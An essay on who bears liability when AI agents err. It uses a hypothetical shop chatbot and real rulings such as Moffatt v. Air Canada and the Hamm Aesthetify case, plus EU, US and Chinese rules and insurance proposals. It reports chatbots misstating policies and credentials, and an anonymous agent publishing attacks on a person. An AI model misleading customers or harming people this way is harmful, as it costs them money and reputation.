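Suppose a customer of the kitchenware shop buys a £340 food mixer as a wedding present and asks Robin how long the couple will have to report damage. Robin answers 90 days, but the policy gives them 30. The couple open the box on day 50 and find a cracked bowl, and the shop refuses a refund. Leaving aside any statutory rights, somebody has lost £340 because of a sentence that no person wrote. Real agents make this kind of mistake. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, a support bot at the coding company Cursor told a developer in April 2025 about a new one-device limit that did not exist.

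### What each party knew, controlled and promised

Suppose also that the owner had paid a freelancer to build Robin, so that provider, builder, operator and user are four different parties.

| Party | Knew | Controlled | Promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | That models sometimes misstate documents | The model's training and updates | A service to the shop, on its own terms |
| Builder (freelancer) | The policy and the prompt | The prompt, tools and tests, until handover | A working agent to the shop |
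| Operator (shop) | The policy, and what Robin told customers if anyone read the logs | Whether Robin runs and what it may do | Refunds to customers under the policy |
| User (customer) | What Robin and the website told them | The question, and whether to check the answer | Payment for the mixer |

Each of them can blame another. The provider can say that the shop gave customers an untested agent. The freelancer can say that the input contained the correct deadline and the model got it wrong. The owner wrote an accurate policy, didn't build Robin and can't inspect the model. All three can say that the customer should have read the policy page, and the customer can reply that the shop offered Robin to answer questions. All of this may be true, so working out who contributed to the mistake doesn't settle who should pay for it.

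The main argument for making the provider pay is that one improvement to a model can prevent the same mistake in thousands of shops. But nobody at the provider read this shop's policy, and at current prices a thousand refund requests on the cheapest models cost about $0.60, so one £340 claim would cancel the revenue from more than half a million of them. A provider that had to pay such claims would charge far more or turn small shops away. The provider is more clearly responsible when the fault would appear in almost any agent built on its model, for example if the model readily explains how to poison someone, or when it replaces a model's weights without notice, which Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers do.

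The freelancer was probably more aware than the owner that models misquote documents, and could have made the software add the real deadline to every answer about refunds. It seems fair for the freelancer to answer to the owner for careless work. Making the freelancer answer to customers is harder to defend, because after the handover the owner can rewrite the prompt, switch models or leave Robin running for years.

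The case against the owner is stronger. The owner chose to let Robin speak for the shop, can read its conversations and can switch it off. The shop also keeps the money when Robin wrongly refuses a refund, so making it repay customers would give the owner a reason to pay for testing. The incentive would still be fairly weak, because many customers won't pursue £38.

Even thorough testing won't find every fault in Robin or in a new employee, yet businesses generally pay for their employees' mistakes.

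Blaming the customer makes the least sense here, because there would be little point in asking Robin if customers had to check every answer against the policy page. That reasoning doesn't cover a customer who tricks Robin with a planted note, or one whose own agent does the buying. Visa and OpenAI have announced a partnership on agents that make purchases for people, and Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* raises the question of whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want. A customer using such an agent is close to being its operator, but has little control over how it works.

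### Decisions against companies

Courts and tribunals have so far mostly held the operator responsible. An early example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt flew, applied within a week and was refused.

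Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt suffered a loss by reasonably relying on that statement. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, so the airline owed the difference of C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

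On this reasoning, the shop would owe the buyer of the mixer £340. But a better-prepared company might do better than Air Canada did in *Moffatt*. The airline offered no information about how its chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. Because the claim was about carelessness, proof of thorough testing might also help a company. The decision came 15 months after the first refund request, and most people would not wait that long for £38.

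A German judgment of 12 May 2026 goes further and addresses almost every excuse Robin's owner could make. A website chatbot for Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, described the company's two managing directors as medical specialists. They are doctors but have no specialist qualification, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued. Aesthetify replied that a contractor had built the chatbot, that its source material contained no such claim, that it worked autonomously, and that people know AI makes mistakes.

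The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of these arguments. It treated the chatbot as a technical means by which the company communicated, so the false answers were the company's own commercial conduct. After the complaint, Aesthetify had fixed the problem with an instruction in the prompt and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist. The judges took this as proof that the company had controlled the chatbot all along. They also thought that patients were bound to ask about qualifications, so the company should have prepared for this. A question to Robin about the refund deadline is at least as predictable. The court found no evidence that consumers generally distrust chatbots, and thought many trust a machine's answer more than a person's.

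The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. It did not decide whether a company is also responsible for a false statement that a user provokes with a leading question. The ruling may not stand. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final.

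DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the two cases as a possible trend towards strict liability, under which a company is liable however careful it was. Strict liability fits the Hamm judgment better than *Moffatt*, where the company was held liable because it had not taken reasonable care.

Two other German courts have ruled against companies over false statements to the public. The Hamburg case concerned the chatbot Grok's claim that an association received government funding, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. Schneier and Sanders (2026) note with approval in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You,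 Who Is to Blame?* that the Munich judges also rejected the argument that users can check for themselves. Google and the company behind Grok make their own models, and neither Air Canada nor Aesthetify sued its supplier, so none of these decisions settles how an operator and a separate model provider should share a loss.

Companies have not been consistent about what their chatbots are. According to the Prindle Institute (2026), Google holds that its AI is not the sort of thing that is responsible for its outputs, while Character.AI's owner argued in a lawsuit over a teenager's death that its chatbot's outputs were free speech. A US court declined to accept that argument in 2025. As of June 2026, DLA Piper had found no US decision like *Moffatt* or Hamm.

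### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. The company that trained Robin's model is therefore the provider of the model, while the shop is probably the provider of Robin, even if a freelancer built it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a very similar example, an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name. The shop is also a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. A British shop could fall under these rules if it sells to customers in Ireland.

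A company that changes somebody else's finished system and runs the result under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. The guidelines mention new training data as one such change. It is less clear whether adding a five-sentence persona to a ready-made agent would count. Becoming the provider of the underlying model takes a much larger change. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and training on several hundred refund emails would use far less.

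The main duty on Robin's provider comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The provider of a system that talks to people must design it so that they learn by the start of the conversation that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that agents should also disclose whom they act for, and that if a builder can't predict whether an agent will meet people, the agent should identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. On this reading, Robin's claim to have fifteen years of experience is misleading and also a legal problem. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

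System providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, with some exceptions. A small shop could hardly build this itself, so the Commission encourages model companies to include it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The same regulation postpones the Act's stricter requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A refund agent would probably not be high-risk anyway. Article 50 helps customers know what they are talking to, but it doesn't determine who must refund the £340.

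### The United States, China and Singapore

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to large developers of models, so they don't cover most people who assemble agents. California's AB 316 is more relevant to Robin. It applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system, and bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper explains that they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and each party's share of the fault. The provider, the freelancer and the owner therefore couldn't defend themselves by saying that Robin acted autonomously, but each could still argue that the others were at fault.

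Some state laws apply directly to personas. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI where a reasonable user might be misled, and AB 489 bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Pennsylvania's lawsuit over Emilie, a persona presented as a psychiatrist, relies on the state's existing law against posing as a doctor, so a state may not need a new statute to act against such a persona.

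China has the most detailed rules for personas, which took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services for the public that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service and work assistants are exempt, so the rules would cover an AI girlfriend but not Robin. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main duties. Providers must make clear that the service is AI, remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life seems to be in danger. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They must also assess the service's safety before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

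A therapist persona must also meet the health regulators' requirements, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Where no other law sets a penalty, fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000). Fines of this size would have little effect on a large company, and an order to shut down the service would matter more.

The Chinese rules place nearly all of these duties on the "service provider", although one company may supply the model, another the app, and a user the character. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for leaving the regulated party unclear and propose different duties for direct and indirect providers. The EU's division between models and systems is clearer on this point, but it can make a shop owner the legal provider of an AI system without the owner realising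 it.

Singapore's framework for agents, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit risks before deployment and make people accountable for what agents do. A customer harmed by a shop's agent can't enforce the framework, though the shop owner could use it as a checklist.

### An operator nobody can find

These laws work best against a company with a name, an address and some money. MJ Rathbun's operator has never given a name, and nobody outside knows whether they could pay damages. The problem can be written as a simple formula. If an agent does harm worth $H$, its operator has assets of $A$, and the chance that the victim identifies the operator and wins in court is $p$, then the operator can expect to pay

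$$p \times \min(H, A)$$

In an invented example, an agent causes £20,000 of harm, its operator has £1,000 in assets, and a claim against the operator has a 5% chance of succeeding. The operator can lose no more than the £1,000, so their expected loss is £50. An operator who thinks only of their own costs would not spend an evening testing the agent to avoid that loss.

Most of the rules above don't change $p$ or $A$. AB 316 would prevent the operator from blaming the agent, but only after somebody had found the operator. The EU's disclosure duty would help victims if operators obeyed it, but operators who want to stay hidden won't. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from deployers' duties, but not from providers' duties. A hobbyist who assembles an agent and lets it write to strangers might therefore still have to make it identify itself.

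A victim might look for somebody else to sue. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. *Large libel models* argues that it does not protect an AI company whose program generates a new false accusation. In traditional Section 230 cases, the victim can at least sue the human author in theory, even if that person is abroad, unknown or penniless.

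If courts accept this argument, someone in Shambaugh's position might have a claim against the model's provider. But Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so Shambaugh would first have to learn which one wrote the post. The provider would then argue that it neither wrote nor approved the persona file. Holding providers liable for every insulting post would also give them a strong reason to make their models refuse to write legitimate criticism.

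### Platform duties, identity checks and insurance

One proposal is to give more duties to the platforms that agents use, since these companies are easy to find and can usually pay. China already requires app stores to check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments. The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, do not treat a website that merely hosts AI content as a deployer, and only encourage it to preserve labels and help people recognise AI content.

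The main objection to platform duties is that a platform facing penalties will remove too much. GitHub's staff can't judge every quarrel over rejected code, and deleting all harsh criticism would be the easiest way to avoid penalties. A narrower duty to keep logs and respond quickly to a named victim would avoid much of this excessive removal. It would not have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, but it might have shortened the six days the agent kept running afterwards. Another limit of platform duties is that an app store's checks miss any agent installed from a code repository.

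Identity checks by payment services or hosting companies would raise $p$, but they would also considerably reduce privacy. China's rules require companion users to provide details such as their age and an emergency contact, and a leak could connect those details to intimate conversations. The dispute over selling Character.AI's chats shows that such records can be sold when a company fails.

A partial answer is for the service to disclose the operator's name only under a court order. This would let people keep using agents when they have good reasons for anonymity, such as reporting an employer's misconduct. It would not stop a criminal who uses a stolen identity.

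Compulsory insurance would in effect raise $A$, much as it does for drivers. An insurer might charge less for an agent with payment limits and human approval, which would give owners a reason to add them. But insurers would have trouble setting a price, because few builders have reliable estimates of their agents' error rates, and a change to the prompt or model can make old estimates useless.

Agents that share a model can also fail together. In the earlier example, 1,000 shops each have an agent that breaks down on one day in a hundred. If the failures were independent and cost £340 each, claims would total about £3,400 on a typical day. A shared fault that stopped every agent at once would bring £340,000 in claims on a single day. An insurer would have to hold enough money to cover that day, so premiums would rise. An anonymous operator wouldn't buy the insurance unless a platform demanded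 proof of it, so insurance depends on checking.

Open-source developers have particular reason to worry about all three proposals. Volunteers who publish an agent program can't identify everyone who downloads it, let alone insure them, and many would probably stop publishing if they had to. The AI Act takes some account of this by applying its Article 50 duties to complete open-source systems but not to free components that other people build into a system. It isn't clear whether OpenClaw is a system or a component, because it does nothing until someone connects a model. If it counts as a component, the Article 50 duties for an agent like MJ Rathbun would fall on the person who assembled it.
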